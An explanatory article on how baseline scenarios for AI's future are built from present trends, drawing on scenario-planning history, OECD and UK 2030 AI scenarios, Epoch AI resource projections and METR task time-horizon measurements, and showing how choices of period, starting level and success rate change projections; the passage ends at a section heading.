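# Baseline scenarios for the future of AI: how they are built from present trends and checked for over-read evidence

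## What is a baseline scenario?

A baseline scenario describes a future in which present trends continue and no major break occurs. Planners in government and business write one to have a definite future to plan from and to compare with the futures they fear or hope for. In 2025 and 2026, several public bodies and think tanks published sets of scenarios for artificial intelligence (AI). *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveyed the available methods for exploring AI's future, from novels to expert polls to role-play, and concluded that none reliably predicts where AI is going. According to Avin, these methods can widen the range of futures that people have thought about, so that fewer events surprise them, and give them a common language for arguing about which futures to aim for.

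### Scenario, forecast, projection

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future and how it comes about. *The Use of Scenarios*, a text from the Hudson Institute, the think tank that the strategist Herman Kahn co-founded, describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation, and says analysts do not use it to predict. The sequence matters as much as the end point, because a writer who has to say what happens in 2027, and who reacts to it in 2028, has to deal with details that an abstract discussion can skip. Plausibility is a virtue in a scenario, but the text also advises analysts not to confine themselves to the most plausible cases, since real events often look implausible beforehand and sometimes even afterwards.

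A forecast is a claim that something will happen, usually by some date and with some probability. A projection is only a calculation of what follows if a stated condition holds, so its arithmetic can be correct even if events turn out differently.

A projection, a forecast and a scenario can all start from the same trend, such as growth in the length of programming task that the best AI systems finish successfully half the time. In an invented example, that length is 20 hours of a skilled programmer's work and doubles every six months. A projection extends the trend, so if the doubling continues, the length reaches 320 hours, or eight working weeks, in two years. A forecast gives a probability, such as a 60 per cent chance that some system reaches 320 hours by then. A scenario describes a sequence of events that might follow, and it can be worth writing down even if nobody believes it will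 happen. In this example, software firms might start giving AI systems whole products instead of single bug fixes, and hire fewer juniors. They then find that nobody has time to review the output, and regulators step in after a bad failure at a bank.

People often repeat a projection without the condition it depends on. The oceanographer Roger Revelle gave an example in a discussion in *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. In 1935 a US planning commission projected that the country would have 165 million people in 1990. The man who organised the work pointed out that this held only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued. Everybody used the number and ignored the condition, and by 1965 there were already 190 million Americans.

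A baseline scenario builds a story on projections of this kind. The people who developed the idea disagree about whether such a scenario is also a forecast.

### Where the idea comes from

Muehlhauser (2017) notes that Kahn, a military strategist of the nuclear age, is sometimes called a father of scenario analysis. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published a book, *The Year 2000*, and an article in Daedalus explaining what they call a "surprise-free" projection. It extends long-running changes (spreading industry and affluence, growing cities, more schooling, advancing technology) to the end of the century. It leaves out the kinds of events that had made most of the century's history up to then, including war, revolution, famine, depression and new mass movements. The list of exclusions is long and oddly specific, and it includes a China whose economy grows at 10 per cent a year.

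Kahn and Wiener did not expect events to follow their projection. They sketched what a similar projection might have contained in 1900 and compared it with what happened over the next two thirds of a century, including two world wars, the fall of five dynasties and the Great Depression. Probably no individual or research group would have predicted most of these events. They wrote that it would be very surprising if thirty-three years passed without many political and technological surprises. For the sceptical reader, the projection was useful chiefly as a norm to compare with and disagree with.

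Making this "surprise-free" projection, one of the earliest baselines, also required judgement. A naive projection, the economist's term for one that simply continues current tendencies, put world population in 2000 at about 7.2 billion. Their figure was 6.4 billion, some 800 million lower, because they judged which tendencies would change, using the evidence and theory that already shaped expectations (presumably the expectation that birth rates would fall). They then combined the most likely elements into a "Standard World", their least improbable future, and developed eight variations on it. They admitted that over such a long period no course of events looks much more likely than another, and that some of their choices were close to arbitrary. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission behind the issue, was even more cautious. He reported that his colleagues in a French project,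 Futuribles, had come to distrust extrapolation for anything beyond the most basic baseline.

Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, at first believed that good data would reveal the one true future. He then met too many incompatible predictions that each made sense on its own premises, so he began collecting images of the future from corporate plans, politicians' statements, science fiction and his own students. *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (Dator, 2009) sorts them all into four groups: continued growth, collapse, discipline (a society that restrains itself) and transformation. Dator had by then worked with these groups for three decades, according to *Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures* (Bezold, 2009).

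Continued growth is the closest of Dator's four kinds of future to a baseline. He calls it the official view of all modern governments and by far the most common of the four. Where an economy is stagnating or shrinking, he says, the official future becomes "renewed" growth, which does not extend any recently measured trend. Official expectations and extended trends often coincide, but a writer who assumes that they always do can present a government's hopes as a baseline.

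Dator also holds that no scenario is the most likely and that, in the long run, all four of his futures are equally probable. These equal odds seem more like a rule for running a fair workshop than a measured frequency, because he concludes from them that participants must take every future equally seriously. *Two Scenarios for the Future of Houston* (Hines, 2011) describes the corresponding "continuation" future as the one people usually consider most likely, which is a claim about opinion rather than actual probability.

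Andy Hines and Peter Bishop, who taught futures studies at the University of Houston, do say how likely a baseline is. Bishop (2005), in *Framework Forecasting*, defines a baseline forecast as the extrapolation of present conditions and trends, but adds that no futurist really expects it to occur. Hines and Bishop (2013), in *Framework foresight*, explain that the baseline is more likely than any other single future but still unlikely, because so much can intervene. For example, if the baseline had a 30 per cent chance and seven alternatives had 10 per cent each, the baseline would be three times as likely as any alternative but would still have a 70 per cent chance of not occurring.

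A Houston baseline is built from more than trends. Hines and Bishop also include constants (things that will hardly change before the end date), cycles, announced plans, and projections, which are baseline forecasts that others have already published. In AI, the chip industry's booms and slumps would be a cycle. A company's announcement of a new data centre would be a plan. It may fall through, but the data centre is more likely to be built than if nobody had announced it. Together, these inputs can produce a future quite unlike the present. Two strong trends may conflict, as when a government agency's duties grow for ten years while its budget shrinks, and the baseline then contains a crisis even though nothing unexpected has happened.

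For AI scenarios that end around 2030, Dator and Houston disagree less than they seem to. Dator usually works with horizons of 20 to 50 years. Bishop agrees that the baseline becomes less probable over time, and according to the 2013 paper, trends hold for about ten years but probably not for thirty. The Houston position seems to fit a scenario that looks four or five years ahead better. However, calendar years may be the wrong unit. Hines and Bishop note that eighteen months is a generation for computer chips, while thirty years is an ordinary planning span for an oil platform, so AI could change as much in five years as a slower field does in decades.

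### Three meanings of "baseline" in AI reports

So far, "baseline" has meant a continuation of trends, but AI reports also use the word for a reference that many planners share. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, does this in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. The report presents four scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress, and offers them together as a baseline for analysing future developments. The UK Government Office for Science treats its *AI Scenarios 2030* in much the same way. With a shared set, a labour ministry and an energy ministry can test their plans against the same scenarios and compare results. But the OECD's set as a whole cannot be a continuation of trends, because progress stalls in one scenario and speeds up in another.

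Elsewhere, "baseline" refers to the starting assumptions of a single scenario. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn et al., 2025), a study from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, classifies five futures by how fast AI progresses and how few organisations control it. The baseline assumptions of "The Plateau" are that AI capabilities reach a hard limit once models have used up the good data on the internet, and that private funding for huge new training facilities runs out. Those of "Big AI" are that letting systems "think" for longer produces agents able to transform whole sectors, and that access to computing power determines who leads.

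The two lists have the same label but cannot both be true. The Plateau's "baseline" consists largely of trends that stop. Someone who read the label in Kahn's sense would think it meant the opposite of what Özcan and colleagues mean.

The word's history is one reason to reserve "baseline scenario" for the continuation of trends. Another is that this use commits the writer to a direction and a rate, which readers can check later. A set of scenarios that runs from stall to acceleration will contain nearly any outcome, so it is useful for testing plans but almost useless for judging how accurate its writers were.

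### Trends, signals and the task time horizon

A trend is a change that people have already measured several times over a period, with a direction and a rate. The computing power used to train leading AI models is an example, because researchers have estimated it for one model after another. A signal is a single observation, result or event that may or may not be the start of a trend, such as a laboratory's report that its AI system ran a scientific experiment from start to finish without help. Hines and Bishop sort their evidence along these lines, using trends to build the baseline and weak signals to build alternative futures. A writer who mistakes the laboratory's report for a trend will therefore change the whole baseline.

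A driver is something that pushes a change along. For example, spending on data centres increases the computing power available for training. (The Houston writers count trends as drivers too, so the terms overlap.) A critical uncertainty is a factor that matters greatly to the outcome but that nobody can predict. One example is whether a shortage of good training data will halt progress, which The Plateau depends on. Writers also need an evidence cut-off, the date after which they took in no new information. A scenario published in February with an October cut-off misses four months of AI releases, and a reader who doesn't know the date may assume the writers judged those releases unimportant.

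Many baseline calculations use the task time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the system runs. METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and set an AI system the same tasks. They fit a curve to the system's success rate as the tasks get longer, then read off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A system with a 20-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks of that length, so nobody could rely on it for them. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the same system has a shorter horizon. If the horizon is H today and doubles every D months (the doubling time), then after t months it is H × 2^(t/D).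 In the earlier example, a 20-hour horizon that doubles every six months reaches 20 × 2^(24/6) = 320 hours after two years. With a doubling time of eight months, it reaches 160 hours.

### The two opposite errors

Anyone writing a baseline scenario has to decide which recent changes will last. A lasting change, or established shift, is one that independent evidence confirms and that appears in ordinary use as well as in tests. The writer can err by including a change that turns out to be temporary or by leaving out one that lasts.

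One error is to treat a passing result as a lasting change. Readers of the 1935 population figure did this when they assumed the birth rates of a bad decade were permanent. An early case involving automation came in 1961, when more American men were out of work than at any time since the Great Depression and there was talk that automation would wipe out jobs wholesale. The government's labour statisticians saw no sign of this in their productivity figures. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a US senator, told Bell's commission, in discussions published in Daedalus, that the statisticians had turned out to know more than the alarmists.

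The opposite error is to mistake a lasting change for a temporary one. A writer dismisses the first instances as flukes or laboratory curiosities and keeps extending the older, slower trend. Kahn and Wiener's method makes this mistake easy because its rule against surprises can seem to justify leaving out a change that has already begun.

When a quantity grows by doubling, misjudging whether a recent change in pace will last can lead to a large error. Suppose the task time horizon is now 20 hours, and that it doubled every eight months for years but has doubled every six months since last spring. If the faster pace is a blip and the writer extends it, the two-year forecast will be 320 hours when it should be 160. If the faster pace is real and the writer ignores it, the forecast will be half what it should be. Waiting for more evidence makes the first mistake less likely but the second more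 likely. If the doubling time really is six months, the horizon will quadruple while the writer waits a year for confirmation.

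## How is a baseline built from present trends?

To build a baseline, a writer turns measured rates of change into a description of one particular year. The writer fixes the question, the end date and the evidence cut-off, chooses which variables to follow, and records each one's current level and growth rate. Next, the writer checks whether the computing power, data, electricity and money behind the trends can last until the end date, and states what the scenario holds constant. The writer then extends the trends, explains what would keep them going, and translates the numbers into what AI systems can do.

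The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* presents four scenarios. One of them, "Progress Continues", is a useful example because the OECD published enough of its numbers for a reader to redo the arithmetic. The report documents most of these steps, though in a different order, and is least clear about what the scenario holds constant.

### Question, end date and cut-off

The OECD asks how capable the most advanced AI systems could be by 2030. The question leaves out how many firms will use them and what will happen to wages, which a labour ministry would probably care about more. The advantage of the narrow question is that researchers have already measured much of what it covers.

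The end date of a baseline determines how many doublings the writer has to assume. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the UK government's second set of AI scenarios for 2030. That year was seven years away when officials developed the first set in 2023, and about four years away by June 2026. If the true doubling time is eight months but the writer uses seven, the projection will be almost three times too high after seven years, but less than twice too high after four.

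The OECD used information available up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. The gap between cut-off and publication was longer for GO-Science's first set of scenarios, which came out only in April 2025. The cut-off is also a natural starting point for calculating projections, and there are 56 months between October 2025 and June 2030.

The OECD team reviewed the research literature and interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They also had a wider expert group review the draft scenarios. They used standard strategic foresight methods, such as mapping drivers and scanning for early signs of change. They extrapolated trends mainly to make the scenarios concrete and keep them consistent with one another.

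### Variables and their present rates

"AI capability" is too vague to project forward, so the OECD breaks it down in two ways. The first uses nine indicators, each scored from 1 to 5, where 5 means roughly human level. They cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (how well a system monitors its own reasoning), knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The OECD ties the indicators to human abilities because these change fairly little, whereas AI systems can quickly surpass a benchmark that has no human comparison.

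The OECD's indicators are easy for policymakers to read, but nobody can extrapolate from them because the scenarios start from a single assessment, and calculating a rate of change takes at least two. The OECD therefore describes its 2030 scores as hypothetical.

The other set of variables, METR's measured time horizons for seven kinds of task, does have rates. The last column below gives the OECD's results for Progress Continues.

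| Kind of task | Longest task at 50% success (minutes) | Doubling time (months) | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering PhD-level science questions | 741 | 2.5 | 1 month |
| Solving hard mathematics problems | 119 | 2.9 | over 1 month |
| Software engineering | 137 | 7 | 24 days |
| Driving without human intervention | 93 | 20 | 1 day |
| Using a computer to reach a goal | 1.8 | 4 | over 1 month |
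| Navigating real websites | 2.5 | 5 | 14 days |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.8 | 6 | 2 days |

The figure for driving starts about fifty times higher than the one for general computer use but ends far below it, because it takes five times as long to double. Over nearly five years, the growth rate matters more than the starting level. Software engineering has the best data, and the OECD warns that the other rates are based on fewer observations. Even for software, the 2030 figure depends on which past years writers use to measure the rate and which system's level they start from.

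### Can the inputs keep growing?

METR measured these doubling times while AI companies were rapidly increasing the resources they used. According to the OECD, the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Chips deliver only about 30 per cent more performance per dollar each year, so the cost of the computing power for a leading model rose 2.8-fold a year between 2015 and 2024. At that rate, a training run would cost about 120 times as much after 56 months. The trend in capabilities therefore depends partly on whether investors will pay such sums and whether enough computing capacity can be built.

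The OECD takes its answer largely from *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI. The study examines electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the delays that limit how fast a training run can go). For each one, the researchers estimate the likely supply in 2030 and the largest training run it would allow. They then check whether training runs would exceed that size by 2030 if they kept growing about fourfold a year.

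Epoch AI measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of individual calculations it takes. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. A single data centre campus drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts would support a run of between 10^28 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP, and companies could do larger runs by spreading the work over several sites. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI expected there to be enough chips for 9 × 10^29 FLOP, and that data was the most uncertain constraint because developers might run short of text in about five years. Epoch AI judged that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. The OECD concludes that scaling can continue until then, and that power is likely to become the first limit at around that date.

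A later study, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, extends the check to investment. Google DeepMind, one of the companies scaling up AI, commissioned it, but the conclusions are the researchers' own. They assume that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it can't, and they look for such a reason in each input. On current trends, the largest models in 2030 would use 1,000 times as much computing power as the largest when the study was written, and the cluster of chips to train one would cost about $200 billion. The researchers think this is affordable if AI companies' revenues keep tripling every year. They expect synthetic data (training material that AI systems generate) and images, audio and video to make up for the shortage of text.

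A footnote in the same study suggests how long the trend can last. Training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of leading AI chips grows only 2.3-fold. Both rates can continue for now because the largest run uses only about 2.5 per cent of the chips. But at those rates a single run would need all of them within five to seven years, so a baseline can extend the trend to 2030 but probably not to 2035.

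Electricity is the tightest constraint and the one with the newest evidence. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, written with the Electric Power Research Institute, projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts each. When the paper was written, all the AI data centres in the United States had a combined capacity of about 5 gigawatts. Construction has so far kept pace. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, updated in September 2026, the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. This is slightly faster than the 2.1-fold annual growth in power demand that *AI in 2030* projects for leading AI systems. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold, and the growth in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6-fold.

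However, these figures describe data centres that companies decided to build some time ago. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger sites take longer to build. xAI built Colossus, a 300-megawatt site, in 122 days, but a cluster of that kind more typically takes one to two years. Meta expects to finish Hyperion, which will exceed 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after starting on it. A company that has to commit so far ahead is investing in models two or three generations away, and it may well invest less. Such a slowdown would not yet be visible in the 2026 figures. A baseline can reasonably extend the growth in computing power to 2030, but that growth is much less certain in the last year or two of the period than in the next two years.

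Since 2024, developers have improved their models by training them to reason step by step, and the computing power used for this training was growing tenfold a year. The OECD expected reasoning training to take up most of the computing power available for training in 2026, which would limit its growth to about fourfold a year after that. The OECD's baseline still keeps the seven-month doubling time for software tasks until 2030. This is defensible, because METR measured that rate over six years and reasoning models existed for only the last of them. A baseline that extended the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 would be harder to defend.

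Better algorithms might compensate for slower growth in computing power. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. CFG, the Brussels think tank behind The Plateau and Big AI, multiplies a threefold annual gain from algorithms by the four- to fivefold annual growth in computing power to get an effective gain of 12- to 15-fold a year. This calculation is reliable only if algorithmic progress and computing power can vary independently, and the OECD cites research on both sides of that question. Some of it suggests that the most important algorithmic advances bring little benefit until models are very large. If so, a shortage of computing power would also slow algorithmic progress, reducing both gains in the baseline.

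### What the scenario holds constant

Every baseline holds some things fixed in order to extend present trends. The OECD's main scenarios, for example, explicitly assume that different abilities keep improving at their present relative rates, so physical skills continue to lag behind language. The OECD relaxes this assumption in variants. In "Forgetful AI", memory and learning improve more slowly than in "Progress Continues", which also holds back social skills and problem solving. In "Digital-Only AI", robots and vision fall further behind. Comparing the variants with the main scenario shows the effect of the assumption.

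The OECD treats policy much more loosely. It says the Progress Continues scenario could come about if investment and adoption continue, or if policy supports AI development "deliberately or unintentionally". It adds that technical breakthroughs could produce the same progress even while adoption slows and the public turns against AI. The scenario is therefore compatible with many kinds of politics, but a reader cannot tell which new law would contradict it.

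"Policy stays constant" can mean different things. A writer may assume that laws passed by the cut-off stay as they are, including those that take effect later. Or the writer may assume that governments keep responding as they have recently, so new laws continue to pass at the usual pace. Over five years, these assumptions could lead to quite different rules on data centres, for example.

CFG makes policy depend on how fast AI advances instead of holding it constant. If progress slows, CFG expects national and regional regulation with occasional high-level international agreements, and no government takeover of AI companies, because nobody would feel enough urgency. If progress is fast, governments might regulate strictly, form military partnerships with the companies, or fail to act in time. This is more realistic than assuming the law stays as it was in October 2025, but each policy reaction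 added is another guess, and a baseline with many such guesses is no longer mainly a continuation of trends.

### Extending the trends

Progress Continues keeps each doubling time fixed, so the formula from the earlier 20-hour example applies, with L0 as the starting length and d as the doubling time:

L(t) = L0 × 2^(t/d)

For software engineering, the OECD starts from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. Its annex doesn't show the calculation, but assuming a period of 56 months reproduces its result. That allows 56 / 7 = 8 doublings, and 137 × 2^8 is about 35,000 minutes, or the 24 days the OECD gives. Some other rows of the table don't follow as closely from their starting numbers.

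The "24 days" in the projection are 24-hour days. The task would take a person about 585 hours of work, or 73 eight-hour days, which is between fourteen and fifteen working weeks. A reader who takes "24 days" to mean about a month at the office will underestimate the projection by a factor of three.

The other three scenarios also start from 137 minutes. In Progress Stalls, the length doubles once and stops at 274 minutes, which the OECD gives as 4 hours. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before. The first takes 7 months and the next three take 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4, for a total of about 43 months. The fifth takes another 20 months, so it is a little under two-thirds complete by month 56. That makes about 4.6 doublings and a length of about 3,400 minutes, or a little over two days, which the OECD gives as 2 days.

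In Progress Accelerates, every doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the doubling times are 7, 6.3, 5.67 months and so on. Each term is nine-tenths of the previous one, and the sum of such a series is finite even if it never ends:

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

Under this formula, the task length would double infinitely many times before August 2031 and be undefined after that. No real quantity can do this, and the curve stops being believable well before month 70. The task length doubles fifteen times in the first 56 months, reaching about 75,000 hours, or 37 years of full-time work. By then it is doubling about every seven weeks. Epoch AI assumes that a single large training run takes between two and nine months, so the task length would have to double again before developers could finish training a new model. A modest acceleration can describe the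 next few years, but the formula has no term for whatever would eventually slow the growth.

The OECD limits this problem by extrapolating no further than 43,830 minutes, or one calendar month counted around the clock. It assumes the time horizon stops being a useful measure of capability beyond that, and reports anything longer as "more than one month". The accelerating curve passes the cap after about 41 months, in early 2029, while the baseline would reach it in month 58, just after the end date. The published figures for software in 2030 therefore look close, at 24 days for the baseline and more than one month for the accelerating curve, although the formulas give results that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

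The rate of acceleration is a guess, and the OECD calls its 10 per cent figure "relatively arbitrary". It says the same scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30 per cent, in 2034 with 3 per cent, and in 2037 with no acceleration. The 2027 date follows from the same kind of sum, since 7 / 0.3 is about 23 months, which puts the end of the infinite series of doublings by September 2027. The OECD doesn't give the task length at which the scenario counts as having arrived. All of these dates fit roughly twenty doublings, a millionfold increase, so they depend on extending the curve far past the point where the OECD stops trusting the measure.

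The OECD also calls the extrapolations "one input among many" and says it relied mainly on its review of trends and uncertainties, the literature and the experts. This is a sensible way to treat a calculation with a guessed parameter. However, nobody outside the team can tell how much the 24-day figure influenced the scenario, or what in the text would have to change if the true figure for 2030 turned out to be five days.

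### The causal account

A writer turns a set of numbers into a scenario by explaining how they would come about. The OECD does this for each scenario in a passage headed "How we get here". In the scenario called Progress Continues, growth in computing power and data meets no serious limit before 2030, and developers overcome many of AI's present weaknesses in memory, planning and creativity, either by extending existing methods or through new breakthroughs. The OECD adds a historical parallel, that the power of computer chips doubled about every two years over five decades, and lists reasons for and against the scenario. One reason against it is that even new methods may not enable AI systems to keep learning after training.

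This passage lists conditions under which the trend would continue, many of them alternatives to one another. It has no dated events between 2025 and 2030, so it is closer to a justified projection than to a scenario in Kahn's sense, which is a sequence of events that leads to some situation. The OECD keeps it loose because it wants each scenario to stand for a broad class of futures, but this also means that hardly anything that happens in 2027 could show that the account is wrong.

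A writer who wants a tighter account can start by listing variables and noting how they affect one another. For AI, the list might include capabilities, computing power, security, access to the models, accidents and misuse, public opinion, regulation and relations between states. For instance, more capable systems make accidents more serious, and serious accidents change public opinion, which puts pressure on regulators, whose rules affect how fast developers can move. The writer can base the scenario's overall course on steady trends, such as the growth of training runs, and use the links between variables to work out specific events.

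Suppose the baseline has data centre capacity doubling every ten months. In some districts the new sites push up electricity bills, residents organise against them, and a few councils refuse planning permission. Developers then look for sites further away, where connecting to the grid takes longer, and the growth in computing power slows. The trend's own effects have weakened it, without any outside shock. A forecaster would miss this by only extending the curve, or by holding planning policy constant without considering how data centre growth affects electricity bills.

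The links also show what kind of uncertainty the writer faces. How a particular council will vote is partly chance, and more research will not settle it. Whether a large data centre raises local bills is a factual question that the writer may not have answered yet, and an energy economist might settle it quickly. If the baseline doesn't distinguish between the two, readers may argue over a detail that nobody has looked up. Links that depend on a single decision, such as whether a government takes over a leading laboratory, usually belong in an alternative scenario, because a baseline that needs one decision to go a particular way is no longer following a trend.

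### From task lengths to abilities

The last step is to describe what a system at these levels could do. In Progress Continues, the OECD describes AI systems that complete many entirely digital professional tasks, such as software projects, that would take a person about a month. The systems work with considerable independence within goals and limits that people set. Robots manage some complex tasks outside factories and warehouses, including some that involve people. Six of the nine indicators reach level 4, while social interaction, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence reach level 3. Problem solving and metacognition rise by two levels and the rest by one.

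No formula converts 24 days of software work into a score of 4 for problem solving. The OECD acknowledges that its seven kinds of task do not correspond directly to the nine indicators, so the scores are informed judgements. Relying on judgement is not a fault in itself, but the scores deserve less confidence than the calculations printed beside them.

The scenario's text departs furthest from its projections on reliability. The OECD says that systems in this scenario complete month-long tasks "with high reliability", but all seven projections are for a 50 per cent success rate. According to one of its endnotes, task lengths at 80 per cent success would be five to ten times shorter if present relationships hold. For software in 2030, that means roughly 60 to 120 hours of human work, or one and a half to three working weeks. Even at that length, the system would fail one task in five, which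 few employers would call high reliability. The claim may be right, but support for it has to come from one of the scenario's other inputs.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates only from benchmarks where AI systems are already improving, and treats the resulting projections as a minimum. It projects that by 2030 AI systems will write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures in biology. The method can't be used to predict when AI will match a skilled person at every cognitive task, because existing benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI.

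The researchers then ask what else has to happen before an AI ability changes anything outside the computer. Work in software and mathematics rarely has to wait for experiments, so the researchers expect early effects there. Medicine is much slower. Drugs that regulators approve by 2030 are already in development, and Epoch AI thinks that under present rules, AI's contributions are unlikely to have led to approved products by then, however good the systems become at biology.

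## Which past trend should the baseline continue?

The OECD's baseline assumes that the length of software task AI can complete will double every seven months until 2030. That rate comes from METR's measurements since 2019, but they also include faster rates that could equally be called the present trend. "Present trends continue" has a definite meaning only after the writer chooses what to measure, the period to take the rate from, a starting level, a success rate and a type of curve. Some of these choices shift the result by a few months, while the choice of period can change it by a factor of more than a thousand.

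### The period

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the series on a larger set of tasks and gave doubling times for three periods. Its longest time horizon was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. 30 June 2030 is 1,679 days after that release.

| Period the rate comes from | Doubling time (days) | Growth per year | Doublings by 30 June 2030 | Task length then (hours of human work) |
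|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 3.6-fold | 8.5 | 2,000 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 6.9-fold | 12.8 | 39,000 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 17-fold | 19.0 | 2.7 million |

METR published the doubling times and the starting value. The author calculated the last three columns using the same formula as the OECD's projection.

At METR's rate of 167 working hours a month, 2,000 hours is about a year's work for one person, 39,000 hours is nearly twenty years, and 2.7 million hours is about 1,350 years. Nobody can time a person on a job of that size. Any organisation that took it on would divide it among many people, and METR only counts something as a task if people can't easily split it up. At that length, "hours of human work" no longer measures anything, so the 2.7 million hours are not a forecast of what AI systems will do in 2030.

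The smaller figures are also far beyond the evidence. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a note by one of the researchers who developed the measure, calls it "fraught" to speculate about time horizons of months or years. METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, and METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. METR posted that warning on 8 May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, the last model in its log of updates. The time horizon passes 16 hours in April 2026 at the fastest of the three rates and by October 2026 at the slowest. METR's present tasks can't be used to check any figures in the table above 16 hours.

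### The starting level

The OECD started its software projection from 137 minutes, the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5. Elsewhere in the same annex, it gives this time horizon as 217 minutes. That is probably a slip, since METR's page has 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes. In January 2026, after the OECD's evidence cut-off, METR raised its estimate for GPT-5 to 214 minutes on the new set of tasks, which is close to the OECD's 217 by coincidence.

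The OECD got 24 days by doubling 137 minutes eight times. Starting from 217 minutes gives 38.6 days, and starting from 214 minutes gives 38 days. Both are more than 900 hours of human work, compared with 585 hours in the OECD's projection. Both also exceed the one-month limit at which the OECD stops extrapolating, so the baseline's entry for software would change to "more than one month", the same as in the accelerating scenario. The underlying trend changes much less, because going from 137 to 214 minutes is about two-thirds of a doubling. At the OECD's rate, that shifts the whole projection only four and a half months earlier.

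METR's newer starting values are no more certain. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and at the slowest of the three rates, that range alone puts the 2030 figure anywhere between about 1,060 and 4,500 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then reported that an unintended penalty had made the curves METR fits to each model's success rates too shallow, which inflated the 50 per cent values of the strongest models. Correcting this in March 2026 lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent and affected earlier models less. The January table predates the correction, so 320 minutes is probably somewhat too high.

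Another weakness is the small number of long tasks. The 228 tasks include 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five of those. It estimated the length of the other 26, and it thinks 80 per cent of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Tom Cunningham, also of METR, has pointed out that if the estimates for long tasks are systematically wrong, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

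With so few tasks, a handful can change the estimate substantially. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, but at 7 hours 11 minutes when it left out the publicly available tasks. Almost all the difference came from a few machine-learning engineering problems that Opus 4.6 solved far more often than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the gap is mostly noise.

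The easiest tasks can distort the value as well. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and the result fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks lowered the value because it let the fitted curve drop more steeply. METR thinks most reasonable changes to the method would lower recent 50 per cent values, though the new values would generally stay within the very wide confidence intervals.

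### The success rate

The same fitted curve gives a time horizon for any success rate. If h is the task length at 50 per cent success and β is the steepness of the curve, then:

length at 80 per cent success = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model can therefore be better at long tasks than an earlier one and still have a lower 80 per cent value, if its curve is flatter. At the end of 2025, the 50 per cent value on METR's older set of tasks rose from 173 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* records that the 80 per cent value fell from 32 minutes to 27 between the same two models, so a writer following that series would have seen no progress.

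At METR's slowest growth rate, the series for 80 per cent success rises from 27 minutes to 168 hours in mid-2030. That is about one month of work, instead of the year reached at 50 per cent success. METR finds that the two series grow at similar rates over the long run, so the choice of success rate mainly affects the level. A baseline still needs to state which success rate it uses. The OECD's chart of its four scenarios is for 80 per cent success, while the figures printed beside the scenarios are for 50 per cent.

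Even "80 per cent success" has more than one meaning. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, separates the chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length from the average chance over all tasks of that length. Tasks that take people equally long vary enormously in how hard they are for AI, and the very hard ones lower the average. For what seems to be Opus 4.5, the reanalysis puts the task length for 80 per cent success at about 110 minutes on the first definition and about 5 on the second, while METR's own figure is 42. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the average over all tasks is the right definition, but his model gave results about twice as high as METR's. A planner who wants to know whether a system will manage the next job needs this second definition, but estimates based on it so far differ widely.

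### The curve

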